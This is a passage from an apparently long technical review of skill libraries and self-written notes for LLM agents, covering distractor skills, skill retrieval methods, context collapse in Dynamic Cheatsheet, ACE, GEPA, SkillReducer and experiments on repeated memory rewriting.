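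Shadowing accounted for 17 points of Haiku's 26-point drop, but only 4 points of Sonnet's 15-point drop. Shadowing also includes runs in which the agent opened no skill, and these made up most of the change. Their share rose from 12.0% to 38.5%, almost entirely because of Haiku. At 202 skills, the agents opened a distractor in about 9% of runs (44 of 494).

In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, the agent wrongly opened a skill for extracting video frames in all 26 runs, because its description seemed to fit better than those of the helpful skills. Song and Wei's counts of such cases don't agree. Another table lists five pairs of tasks and distractors in which the agent picked the distractor first, for a total of 109 runs at the same library size, more than twice the 44.

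### Did the baseline start too high?

Song and Wei kept only tasks where every helpful skill, tested alone, had raised a model's success rate by at least four percentage points over the no-store baseline. This left 21 tasks for Haiku and 17 for Sonnet, so their results apply to tasks where skills help, not to SkillsBench as a whole. The rule makes sense because if skills don't help with a task, there is no benefit to lose as the library grows.

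Reusing the screening runs as the baseline could also exaggerate the drop. The final experiment had about 14 runs per task and model with only the helpful skills installed. If the screening used similar numbers, one extra success would raise the success rate by about seven points and put a useless skill over the threshold. A baseline that reused those lucky runs would be too high, so later results would look worse even if the added skills had no effect. For a task with one helpful skill, the screening test and the baseline are the same condition, so the runs would have been easy to reuse. The paper doesn't say whether the baseline runs were new.

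Luck in the baseline can't explain why the drop grows from 8 points at 52 skills to 21 at 202. All three library sizes share the same baseline, so an inflated one would add the same amount to each drop. The growth is therefore better evidence than the drop at any one size.

### Libraries the agent did not write

The main limit of these experiments is that the tested agent had not written any of the added skills during earlier work. Some were synthetic, some came from public repositories, and Song and Wei's were written by the people who created other benchmark tasks. *Library Drift*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, does study libraries that agents write for themselves, and links unchecked growth to worse retrieval and stalled performance.

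Growth might harm an agent's own library more or less than it harmed the one in the synthetic experiment. An agent that handles invoices all year would write many similarly worded entries about them, and similar descriptions confused the models in that experiment. But opening a near-copy of the right skill may do no harm if it contains the same advice. Markovitch and Scott found something like this in FUNES, whose overlapping macros could replace one another. An experiment that counts only one skill as correct can't detect that benefit.

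The results also apply mainly to libraries that use progressive disclosure. Each entry added to a playbook clutters the context further, so even a precise estimate of a skill library's context overhead would not show how much a growing playbook distracts the agent.

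## Experiments on why the right skill is not opened

An agent with a large library can miss the right skill by opening a wrong one or by opening nothing. Clearer descriptions might help an agent that confuses two similar skills, but they won't help one that starts work without considering its skills. Several research groups have therefore recorded which skills agents open, as well as whether the agents complete the task.

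### Agents that stop opening skills

Liu, Chen and Zhang used 82 SkillsBench tasks and added up to 1,000 distractor skills, sampled from a public skill market without regard to the task. The agents ran on three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The researchers use "implicit routing" to mean the usual arrangement, in which the agent chooses skills while it works. They measured recall, here the share of a task's needed skills that the agent opened.

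| Distractors added | Recall | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Opening the wrong skill explains little of this decline. Even with 1,000 distractors, agents opened a distractor in only about 7% of runs. In about 4% of runs, they opened one whose description closely resembled that of a needed skill they had missed, such as `pdf-reader` instead of `pdf`. A lack of instructions doesn't explain the decline either, since the agents' prompt already included an instruction to check for a matching skill before running any command.

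The same models did much better when they only had to choose skills. Given the task and the full list with 1,000 distractors, they named 73.9% of the needed skills. GLM-5 named 82.5%, although it had opened only 20.9% while carrying out the task. Liu, Chen and Zhang conclude that the models can still identify the right skills but neglect to open them during the task.

Distractors did make the needed skills harder to recognize, though. When the models only had to choose skills, recall fell by 24.5 points, from 98.4% with no distractors to 73.9%. When they also had to do the task, it fell by 46.2 points. A large library therefore seems to make it harder both to recognize the right skills and to choose them while working.

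### Descriptions or sheer length?

Adding 1,000 distractors raised the average input from 485,000 tokens per run to 1.95 million. To test whether length alone caused the drop in recall, Liu, Chen and Zhang masked each distractor by replacing its name, description and file location with placeholders of about the same length, and left the needed skills readable. On a subset of ten tasks, recall was 73.5% without distractors, 18.6% with 1,000 ordinary distractors and 63.9% with 1,000 masked ones. Length therefore seems to account for only about 10 of the 55 percentage points lost.

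Masking the descriptions alone raised recall to 63.3%, almost as much as masking everything. Masking only the names raised it to 43.7%, and masking only the locations to 47.5%. These partial tests had just 30 runs each, but they suggest that the descriptions cause most of the loss in recall.

However, a thousand rows of identical placeholders are unusually easy to ignore, and they make the few readable skills stand out. The experiment shows that real descriptions do more harm than the same amount of filler. Liu, Chen and Zhang suggest this is because the descriptions look like plausible things to do, but any other meaningful text might distract an agent just as much. They could test this by filling the same space with unrelated prose.

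Reminding agents in the prompt to consider their skills before starting helped only partly, raising recall on the ten tasks from 18.6% to 44.6%. The agents' opening plans included 39.9% of the needed skills, while models that saw nearly the same text but only had to choose skills named 70.6%. Some agents also failed to follow their own plans. On a cruise-control task, GLM-5 said it would open three skills, but it opened only one and failed the task.

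### Why success rates hide the failure

Liu, Chen and Zhang also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the tasks. With 1,000 distractors, its recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, a difference of one task. Someone tracking only the success rate would not have noticed that Claude was missing most of the skills it needed.

Success held up partly because capable models can often find another way to do a task. The scoring also hides some of the loss, because a task counts as solved if any of three runs succeeds, whereas recall is averaged over all runs. An agent with a 31% chance of opening a skill in each run has a 67% chance of opening it at least once in three independent runs.

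Recall doesn't predict success well across models either. GPT-5.4 kept more of its recall than Claude did, with a drop from 76.2% to 49.3%, but solved four fewer tasks. With only 37 tasks, that contrast could be due to chance.

Lack of need explains little of why models leave skills closed. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models open skills more often when they need them. For each task, a word search picked 50 candidates from a collection of 26,262 skills, and a model could open any of them. When the candidates included a needed skill, the eight models tested opened a skill in 36.9% of the tasks they could solve without one and in 36.9% of the tasks they couldn't. GPT-5.4 was slightly more likely to open a skill for tasks it couldn't solve without one (40.2%) than for tasks it could (34.4%).

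### Small libraries and different agent software

In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in much smaller libraries. They installed the right skill alone or with 9, 19 or 29 randomly chosen distractors, and recorded whether the agent opened the right skill, a wrong one or none. Most of the decline in opening the right skill came between 1 and 10 skills, with little change after that. In the larger libraries, most failures were runs in which the agent opened no skill, while wrong choices stayed below a few percent.

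How often a model opens the right skill also depends on the software that runs it. In the main test of 177 tasks, GLM-5.1 opened the right skill 32% of the time in Claude Code and 71% of the time in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. GPT-5.5 opened it about 97% of the time in both. A model's result in one program may therefore not hold in another.

When Han and colleagues put the skill's full text into the initial instructions, as a playbook would, models used it more often. When a model used the skill both with the text supplied this way and when it had to open the skill on demand, it followed the instructions about equally well. The main obstacle was therefore getting the model to start using the skill. However, *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) reports that with all skills loaded at once, Qwen3-8B found the right one less reliably as the library grew. Reading skills on demand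 takes more model calls, which adds delay.

Urging agents to open more skills could also lead them to open ones they don't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that were similar in subject to a skill but didn't need its procedure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, which opened the right skill most reliably when it was needed, were also among the most likely to open one unnecessarily. Even the right skill can hurt performance if the agent follows it badly. When a run scored below about 0.5 out of 1 for following a skill, the model completed less of the task than it did without any skills.

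### No skill or the wrong skill?

Other researchers stress that models choose the wrong skill. Chen and colleagues found that models confused neighboring skills and picked overly general ones. *SkillCoach* describes the search for the right skill as fragile when a library contains plausible alternatives.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count failures. When a test asks a model to name a skill, the model has to answer even if it would have opened nothing while working, so its failure counts as a wrong choice. Liu, Chen and Zhang's results show how much this can matter. With 100 distractors, 95–98% of the skills that agents opened while working were right, compared with only 84.5% of the choices made by a selection step that chose from the same library in advance. Song and Wei's figures for skill shadowing also combine opening no skill with opening the wrong one, and mostly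 reflect runs that opened none.

Overlap between the added and needed skills probably matters too. Liu, Chen and Zhang chose distractors without regard to the task, as did Han and colleagues, so few distractors overlapped closely with the needed skill. The wrong choices in both studies still mostly involved overlapping skills, as in the *SkillSeam* experiment. Han and colleagues' examples were broad skills such as `test-driven-development` and `software-architecture`.

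Models differ too, but not enough to explain the disagreement. With 1,000 distractors, GLM-5 opened no skills in 64.9% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 31.3%. Of the skills that MiniMax M2.5 opened, 76% were right, compared with 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But recall fell sharply for all six models that Liu, Chen and Zhang tested.

There is therefore good evidence that agents mostly open nothing when the added skills are unrelated to the task. The evidence is weaker for libraries full of similar skills, which an agent may write for itself. A better test would keep the library the same size, vary how similar its skills are, and count how often the agent opens nothing and how often it opens the wrong skill while it works.

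### Choosing before the work starts

If agents neglect skills because they are busy with the task, a separate step could choose the skills first. Liu, Chen and Zhang tried this in three ways, each of which passed at most five skills to the agent:

- A model read all the names and descriptions and chose from them.
- An embedding search picked the five skills whose descriptions were closest to the task.
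- A combined method had a model write several short search queries, each for a different ability the task might require. An embedding search collected about 100 candidates, and a model made the final choice.

The agent then saw only the descriptions of the chosen skills and still had to open them. With 1,000 distractors, the results were:

| Who or what chose | Tasks solved | Recall of opened skills | Needed skills available to the agent, of 2.52 on average | Tokens per run | Median delay |
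|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, while working | 38.6% | 27.4% | 2.52 | 1,966,000 | none |
| A model | 51.6% | 62.0% | 1.78 | 547,000 | 19 seconds |
| Embedding search | 46.5% | 58.6% | 1.85 | 503,000 | not measured |
| Both | 52.8% | 67.1% | 1.97 | 554,000 | 41 seconds |

When a model helped choose the skills, agents solved as many tasks as they had with no distractors. They also used less than a third of the tokens, because their context no longer included a thousand skill descriptions at every step. The delay was small compared with the average run of 17 minutes, but it would be noticeable in a one-minute task.

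On average, even the combined method left out about one needed skill in five, and the agent couldn't go back for a skill that it turned out to need later. With only 10 distractors, none of the three methods improved on the agent's own choice. With 10,000 distractors, the list was too long for a model to read in full, and agents solved 50.4% of tasks with the combined method and 41.5% with embedding search alone.

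Su and colleagues found a similar advantage on 5,400 problems in areas such as mathematics, medical calculation and programming. Averaged over six open-weight models, the success rate was 44.0% without skills, 48.3% when the model could open any of 50 candidate skills as it worked, 55.2% when it first had to choose one of the same 50, and 61.4% when the researchers supplied the right skills. Some of the gain from choosing first may come from being required to use a skill at all. Su and colleagues also built the problems around skills that usually help, which makes compulsory use look better than it might elsewhere.

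### Narrowing the search by category

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes hierarchical retrieval as a search that narrows step by step. A model might first choose "finance", then "invoices", then one of the skills for invoices. It never has to compare the whole library at once, but if it chooses the wrong category at the first step, it can't reach the right skill.

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Xiaoxiao Li (2026) tried hierarchical retrieval in the synthetic experiment with up to 200 skills, and reports that it reduced the loss of accuracy in large libraries. Sorting by category puts the most similar skills together, so it would not have helped models that already recognized the right kind of work and then merely guessed among its five skills. The improvement suggests that the models can compare similar skills better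 in a short list. Li describes the results as initial, and the test measured only the choice of skill, not how much hierarchical retrieval would help an agent complete its work.

### Searching the full text

A short description can leave out the detail that makes a skill the right one. In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a collection of about 80,000 skills, in which the median description had 21 words and the median set of instructions had 704. They tested search systems on 75 SkillsBench tasks. The best general-purpose system ranked a needed skill first for 68.0% of tasks when it had access to the instructions, and for 24.0% when it had only names and descriptions.

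This seems to conflict with Liu, Chen and Zhang's finding that models could choose quite well from descriptions alone. But those models could name up to five skills from a list of about 1,000, and a description that distinguishes a skill from that many others may not distinguish it from 80,000.

SkillRouter, the researchers' own system, uses two small models. One embeds each skill's name, its description and the first 2,500 characters of its instructions, then retrieves the 20 skills that most closely match the task. The other compares those 20 in more detail and reorders them. SkillRouter ranked a needed skill first for 74.0% of tasks, with a median delay of half a second.

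The effect on agents was smaller. Four agents completed 14.9% of the tasks with no skills and 32.7% with the right ones. They completed 27.6% with SkillRouter's top choice and 25.8% with the best general-purpose system's. With 900 runs for each system, a difference of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. When a task needed several skills, SkillRouter put all of them in its top ten only 35% of the time.

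A stronger model can do better, at least at finding every skill a task needs. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes a system in which an agent searches the library before the work begins. In a collection of 79,141 skills, the share of tasks for which GPT-5.5 had every needed skill in its top ten was 16 percentage points higher than SkillRouter's. GPT-5.4 mini did well in smaller collections, but its performance dropped sharply at 50,000 skills.

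Better descriptions might provide some of the same benefit using fewer resources. Zheng and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions of the needed skills after reading their full instructions. Three systems that saw only names and descriptions then ranked a needed skill first for 53–61% of tasks, up from 24–27%. These results probably overstate the benefit because only the needed skills got new descriptions, which may have made them stand out.

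### Following links between skills

Some needed skills don't resemble the task. For example, a request for a calculation may not mention the file converter that has to run first. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to find such skills by linking skills to each other in advance. The system links one skill to another if the first skill's output can serve as the second's input. It also uses a language model to check other possible links, such as those between steps that often follow each other.

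For a new task, the system gives each skill a starting score based on similar meaning and shared words. It then spreads the scores along the links by repeating this calculation until they settle:

```
s(new) = α × p + (1 − α) × Tᵀ × s(old)
```

Here p holds the starting scores, s holds the current scores, and T sets the share of each skill's score that passes to each linked skill. The number α, between 0 and 1, keeps the result tied to the skills that matched the task directly. T also passes scores backwards along the links, so a high score for the calculation raises the converter's score. The agent receives at most eight skills, in shortened form.

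The researchers tested this on SkillsBench with a library of 1,000 skills. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the average score was 27.4% when the agent had the whole library, 21.5% with embedding search and 34.4% with the graph. The graph used 1.38 million tokens per run, compared with 3.19 million for the whole library. When scores could spread only forwards through the graph, the average result fell to 25.3%, lower than the 29.3% without any spreading. Forward links lead to skills that use the calculation's result, but the agent needs the skills that prepare for the calculation.

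The graph brought no benefit in a library of 200 skills, where it scored 32.1% against 32.5% for the whole library. Each figure comes from only two runs, although the graph also had the highest average score with two other models. Embedding search did worse than the whole library here, but better in Liu, Chen and Zhang's experiment with 1,000 distractors. The experiments used different models and presented the skills differently, so it isn't clear which difference caused the conflicting results. A library's owner can't assume that embedding search will help.

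Building the graph costs only $0.29 for 200 skills and $2.36 for 2,000. But 59 of the 200 skills in the smallest library had no links, so the graph could not help retrieve them. The system also has no way to mark skills as conflicting or out of date, and it can raise an outdated skill's score because that skill is linked to a good match. Conflicts matter because skills that are each relevant to a task may not work together, as *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) points out.

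### Tests on stores that agents wrote

Voyager and ReasoningBank both used embedding search on stores that their agents wrote, and both did better with the stores than without them. Those comparisons don't show whether another way of choosing entries would have worked better, or how well the search works as a store grows.

The main comparisons of the other remedies used skills that the agents had not written for themselves. Liu, Chen and Zhang took their distractors from a market, Zheng and colleagues used a public registry, and Su and colleagues mixed skills from the web with ones they had prepared for the test. Xiaoxiao Li's skills were synthetic, and *Graph-of-Skills* assumes a fixed collection. SkillsVote updates its library from the results of agents' work, but its comparison with SkillRouter used the registry skills.

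An agent's own store could be harder to search than these collections if its entries are very similar or poorly described. When Liu, Li and colleagues removed half the descriptions from their 200-skill library, recall fell by about 15 percentage points, so an agent that saves good procedures under vague descriptions may have trouble finding them again. The agent would still have to open the right entry in a smaller library.

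## A recorded loss of notes and the dispute over brevity

When a model revises an agent's notes or skills, it may shorten or drop entries that the agent still needs, and better search can't recover what was dropped. One recorded case comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a playbook system that rewrites all its notes after every task.

### Rewriting everything after each task

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step loop. A model first answers a question with the current notes in its prompt. It then acts as a curator and writes the next version of the notes after reading the current notes, the question and its answer.

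```
answer(i)  = Gen(task(i), notes(i))
notes(i+1) = Cur(notes(i), task(i), answer(i))
```

The curator has no answer key, so it has to judge for itself whether the answer was right. Whatever it writes replaces the old notes, so an entry survives only if the curator copies it after every task. If each entry had a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, about 37% of entries would survive 100 rewrites. The system doesn't keep earlier questions and answers, so it can't rebuild a lost entry from them. A variant keeps them and looks up the three most similar ones before each rewrite.

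Rewriting worked very well when the notes could be short. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o discovered early on that a short Python program could try every combination, and saved the program in its notes. Its success rate rose from 10% to 93%, or 99% with the variant. Suzgun and colleagues found that successive versions of these notes changed little after the first few puzzles.

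Condensed notes also did better than a complete record. On 30 problems from a 2024 high-school mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 23.3% with no notes, 26.7% with all its earlier questions and answers in the prompt, and 50.0% with rewritten notes.

Suzgun and colleagues noticed that models are better at reading long texts than at reproducing them. The curator sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying the notes. The system keeps only the new text, so the placeholder replaces the notes it refers to. Suzgun and colleagues warned that this could make the notes worse over time, and suggested a structured database that the model wouldn't have to rewrite.

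### From 18,282 tokens to 122

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who built ACE, reported a much larger loss as their example of context collapse. They had run Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the set of tasks in imitation apps. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. After the next rewrite, the notes contained 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%. Accuracy without stored notes was 63.7%, so the notes went from slightly helpful to apparently harmful in one step.

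A single run is enough to show that a model can discard more than 99% of its notes in one rewrite and that nothing in Dynamic Cheatsheet prevents this, but not how often it happens. Zhang and colleagues describe collapse as a general risk when a model rewrites its whole store of notes, which is plausible given how the method works. But they don't report how many runs they examined or how many collapsed.

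Their main results suggest that rewriting often does more good than harm. With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 51.9% across AppWorld's four success measures, compared with 42.4% for the agent with no store. Collapse may have been rare in those runs, or the notes may have recovered afterwards. The results don't include the length of the notes, so we can't tell.

The loss of text is also more certain than the loss of accuracy. AppWorld's normal test set has 168 tasks, and the three percentages match 112, 96 and 107 successes. If each score came from one independent run through those tasks, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 66.7% and 57.1% about 7% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between 57.1% and the baseline about 22% of the time.

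### Why did nearly empty notes score below none?

If the notes did make the agent worse than it was with no store, their length can't be the reason, because 122 tokens take up almost no room. A more likely reason is that the two agents had different instructions. The baseline agent had only AppWorld's usual prompt, which asks for small pieces of code and allows later pieces to reuse variables from earlier ones. The Dynamic Cheatsheet prompt included those instructions but also told the agent to search its notes for useful patterns, explain its reasoning and write self-contained code.

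Suzgun and colleagues had tested the effect of such instructions on other tasks by giving the model the full prompt with the words "(empty cheatsheet)" in place of any notes. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 4.8 points on physics questions, from 75.6% to 70.8%, but rose 16.7 points on the 2024 competition problems, from 20.0% to 36.7%. The instructions alone might therefore explain much of the 6.6-point gap on AppWorld.

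The 122 tokens could also have misled the agent. For example, it might look for lost advice after reading in a placeholder that the advice was preserved. Running the agent on the same prompt with either the long notes, the short notes or no notes would separate these explanations.

### Where the idea of brevity bias came from

The main evidence that Zhang and colleagues give for brevity bias, the drift toward short and generic instructions, comes from Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Alchemist*, who studied prompts for generating software tests. One existing method, OPRO, repeatedly asked a model for a new instruction that would score higher than the previous ones. It produced near-copies:

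- "Create unit tests to verify the correctness of method implementations..."
- "Create unit tests to validate the functionality of specific methods..."
- "Create unit tests to ensure that the methods..."
- "Create unit tests to confirm that the methods..."

These prompts are generic. Gao and colleagues concluded that they were too similar for the search to find better ones, that the resulting tests kept repeating the same mistakes, and that the model lacked information about the software. In one case, the model tried to create an object from an abstract class, which Java doesn't allow, because it had no information about which subclasses it could use. Gao and colleagues did not identify the prompts' length as the problem. The plain prompts they tried at the start were about as short as OPRO's, so the example doesn't show prompts getting shorter over time.

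Their remedy supports the broader argument for including specific detail. It made the model try different kinds of changes, turned common failures into written rules, and added information about related parts of the software. On average, the resulting tests ran 6.19% more lines of code than those from competing methods. However, the gain came from all three measures together, so it doesn't show how much the extra detail helped.

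### How ACE adds to a playbook

ACE uses one language model in three roles, with separate instructions for each:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and notes which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, such as error messages or test results, and works out what went wrong. It can refine this diagnosis up to five times. It also labels the entries that the generator used as helpful, harmful or neutral.
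3. The curator compares the diagnosis with the playbook and writes only the lessons that are missing.
4. Ordinary code numbers each new lesson, adds it to the playbook and updates the counts of helpful and harmful labels.
5. The system compares the entries' embeddings and merges near-duplicates, either after each addition or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context.

In an example from ACE's instructions, an agent has to count a user's Spotify playlists. It reads only ten pages of results and finds 10 of the 23 playlists. The curator adds a lesson about reading every page, which might look like this after a few more tasks:

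```
[ctx-00263] helpful=4 harmful=1 ::
Keep requesting pages until one comes back empty.
```

The curator never has to copy this entry again, so it can't lose the entry by failing to repeat it. But the published instructions allow the curator only to add entries. If a lesson turns out to be wrong, the curator can add a correction but can't change the original, so the playbook may then contain both. Merging might not fix this, since two contradictory sentences about the same subject can have similar embeddings.

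ACE's code updates the counts reliably, whereas Dynamic Cheatsheet leaves this to the model. According to a web page about the older system's code, also titled *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, the prompt tells the model to keep a count for every item, but the code never checks or updates the counts. Even in ACE, the counts depend on labels from a model, the reflector, which guesses from a single attempt whether an entry made a difference. Minton's program instead measured how much time each rule saved.

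### ACE's results in 2025

The table compares versions of ACE on AppWorld's normal test tasks. Each version built its playbook from separate training tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles.

| Version | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No store | 63.7% |
| ACE, but rewriting the whole playbook each time | 67.3% |
| ACE with no reflector and one pass over the training tasks | 70.8% |
| ACE with one pass over the training tasks | 72.0% |
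| Full ACE, with up to five passes | 76.2% |

The second row is better evidence of how much rewriting usually hurts performance than the AppWorld collapse, because it compares finished playbooks instead of two moments in one run. Rewriting the whole playbook lost 8.9 of the 12.5 points that ACE had gained, but still left the agent scoring slightly higher than with no store. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to context collapse, but a gradual loss of detail would produce the same scores.

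The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The full version of ACE completed 76.2% of the tasks with a limit of five refinement rounds, but ACE completed 72.6% with the same limit in a separate test of how many times the reflector should refine its diagnosis.

When the systems learned during the test, ACE averaged 59.5% across AppWorld's four measures and Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 51.9%. But ACE started with a playbook built from the training tasks. Without that playbook, it averaged 56.1%, which reduces its lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

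ACE was also much faster and cheaper to update, because it writes short additions instead of a complete new version. On FiNER, a test of labeling figures in financial documents, updates took about an hour and a half and cost $2.90, compared with 18 hours and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. But the longer playbook makes each later task more expensive. On AppWorld, the agent read more than twice as many tokens per task with ACE's playbook as without it, although much of that text can come from a cache at a lower price.

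ACE still learned bad lessons despite adding entries carefully. When it learned during the FiNER test without seeing the correct answers, it scored 67.3% accuracy, against 70.7% for the model alone. Later tests by other researchers also found harm from ACE's playbooks, so ACE's results are best read as an early success for adding entries over rewriting them, not as proof that its playbooks are safe.

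### GEPA and the case for short prompts

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) present short prompts as an advantage. GEPA improves an AI system's prompts by trial and error. It runs the system on a few tasks, and a model reads the results and rewrites one of the prompts. If the new version scores higher on those tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set. It also keeps older versions that are still the best on at least one task, and may start another rewrite from any of them.

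GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from an earlier method, MIPROv2. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score on six sets of tasks from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7%. Agrawal and colleagues also found that better methods tended to produce shorter prompts. Shorter prompts also reduce cost and delay.

However, MIPROv2's prompts are long because they include several complete worked examples. The comparison therefore favors written instructions over worked examples, but doesn't show whether a short list of lessons is better than a long one. GEPA's own prompts can also grow considerably. For a system that answers questions from several documents, GEPA turned a one-sentence prompt into a detailed guide with strategies, common mistakes and examples.

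Agrawal and colleagues also have evidence that a little irrelevant text can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. They used GEPA to search for additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt kept the task instructions intact, but its additions included facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model gave a placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of its answer. The search was designed to find the worst possible additions, so this is not a typical effect of longer notes.

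How long the notes should be depends partly on the task. Zhang and colleagues accept that the Game of 24 may need only one rule, and that questions requiring facts from several documents often need only brief instructions. GEPA did especially well on those questions. On AppWorld, where an agent has to know many details about different apps, GEPA averaged 46.4% and ACE 59.4%.

GEPA's prompt for AppWorld was also more specific than brevity bias would lead one to expect. It included advice to put files created in March in a folder for Rome and those created in April in one for Santorini. These details may have been right for a training task, but they are useless or misleading for most other filing jobs.

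### Trimming a skill without losing its detail

In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) classified the paragraph-length items in a sample of 90 skills. They counted only 38.5% as instructions for the agent to follow, and most of the rest as background, examples and templates.

The program SkillReducer shortens such skills. A model sorts the contents by type, condenses the instructions and moves the other useful material into separate files, with a note on when to open each one. This reduced the main text of one marketing skill from 2,543 tokens to 540. The program then checks that no important idea has disappeared and tests the new version on five tasks. If the agent does worse, SkillReducer restores the needed text to the main file.

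Across 600 skills, the average score was 0.684 out of 1 with no skill, 0.722 with the original skill and 0.742 with the trimmed version. Trimming improved results for 25% of the skills and worsened them for 14%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the program used the same tasks to correct the trimmed skills and to score them. But only 38 skills were corrected, so this can't have affected most of the results.

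In a smaller test of 50 skills, the choice of what to cut mattered a great deal. The original skills scored 0.921, and the versions trimmed by SkillReducer scored 0.909. Skills that a model simply shortened to the same length scored 0.866, and skills with sentences removed at random scored 0.694. SkillReducer did about as well on skills it cut by more than 80% as on those it cut by less than 20%.

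SkillReducer most often did harm when an example contained a rule that the skill's author hadn't written anywhere else. For instance, a skill might show a report's required format only in a sample report. If SkillReducer moves the sample to another file and the agent doesn't open that file, the agent won't know the format.

Gao and colleagues also report that agents passed all 87 SkillsBench tasks with both the original and trimmed skills. But the agents passed 86 without any skills, so this test could reveal almost no harm or benefit. It was also far easier than the version used by Li and colleagues, whose agents passed an average of 33.9% of tasks without skills.

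### Three choices behind the dispute

Arguments about brevity combine three separate choices: how long each entry should be, how large the store should grow, and how a system should revise it.

| System | Individual entries | Whole store | Method of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Short notes and code | Meant to stay compact | A model rewrites everything, with no test |
| ACE | Short lessons | Grows up to a set limit | A model writes additions and the system merges them |
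| GEPA | Detailed instructions | One prompt for each part of the system | A model rewrites a prompt, and the system tests it before keeping it |
| SkillReducer | Short main text, with details in other files | The same number of skills | A model trims each skill, and the system tests the result |

The two sides hardly disagree about the length of entries. ACE instructs its curator to be concise and to prefer quality over quantity, and SkillReducer's results support short entries as long as the agent can still access the details.

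There is less evidence that a larger store is better. Zhang and colleagues argue that models can pick out what they need from long, detailed notes. But in their own test on FiNER, accuracy was 78.6% when ACE's playbook was limited to 10,000 tokens and 78.3% when the limit was 100,000. Either the playbook never grew past 10,000 tokens, or the additional entries didn't help.

The collapse on AppWorld is mainly evidence about how notes are revised. The 122 tokens were left by an uncontrolled rewrite, so their poor result doesn't show how well 122 carefully chosen tokens would have worked. GEPA also rewrites whole prompts, but a similar loss would do less damage there because GEPA would keep the old prompt if the shorter one scored worse on the sample tasks.

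An agent at work often has no repeatable tasks for testing each new version of its notes. It can still save the old version and compare lengths. A rule that rejected any rewrite that removed more than half the text would have prevented the loss on AppWorld, but it would not stop a model from dropping one important detail at a time.

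## Controlled experiments on repeated rewriting

To test whether rewriting usually harms a store, researchers give a model the same records of past tasks, vary only how it turns them into notes, and compare how well an agent does with each version. The collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122 was a single case, so it couldn't answer this question. The largest set of such experiments is in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the developers of ACE.

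### At once or in a stream

Zhang and colleagues collected records of tasks in several test environments and had a model consolidate them into lessons in two ways. In one, the model read all the records and wrote its lessons in a single pass. In the other, it read the records in batches and updated its lessons after each batch, as an agent at work would. An agent then attempted test tasks with all the lessons in its prompt.

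On ALFWorld, the agent scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower with the streamed lessons than with lessons from a single pass. Both sets came from the same records, so the difference must come from how the model processed the records. The lessons were better when the model consolidated each type of task separately than when a batch mixed several types.

More experience could even cancel the benefit of a store. On WebShop, the researchers used Agent Workflow Memory, which turns records of past tasks into reusable workflows. The agent's success rate on 50 test purchases fell from 0.64 with workflows from 8 examples to 0.20 with workflows from 128, the same rate as with no store. When the agent received the records themselves, its success rate did not fall as the number of records grew.

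A single bad entry can cause much of the harm. One memory store for WebShop held eight workflows, the last of which was an instruction to keep paging through search results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable". With this store, GPT-5.4 mini turned the page 421 times in 50 tasks and solved 7 of them. After the researchers deleted that workflow, it turned the page 181 times and solved 14. The seven extra solved tasks could be due to chance, but the drop in page turns is unlikely to be, and GPT-5 mini showed a drop too.

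### Nineteen puzzles the model could already solve

To rule out bad experience as the cause of bad notes, Zhang and colleagues used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids before and after some change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change to new grids. The puzzles belong to six families, which differ in what the change applies to, such as the largest object or the objects inside a frame. A program generates the puzzles, so the researchers know each one's family and correct solution.

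GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set with no store. The researchers then showed it the same puzzles with their correct solutions, one at a time, and had it update its notes after each. After ten passes through the set, it solved only 10 of the 19 with its notes, or 52.6%. When it consolidated all 19 solutions in one update, it still solved all or nearly all of them. (The paper's abstract puts the failures at 54%, but its graph shows 47%.)

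In one run of this kind, the store ended up with a single entry, an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. On a new puzzle, where the rule was to erase every object of one color, GPT-5.4 followed the entry and got all ten test grids wrong, whereas it got all ten right with no store.

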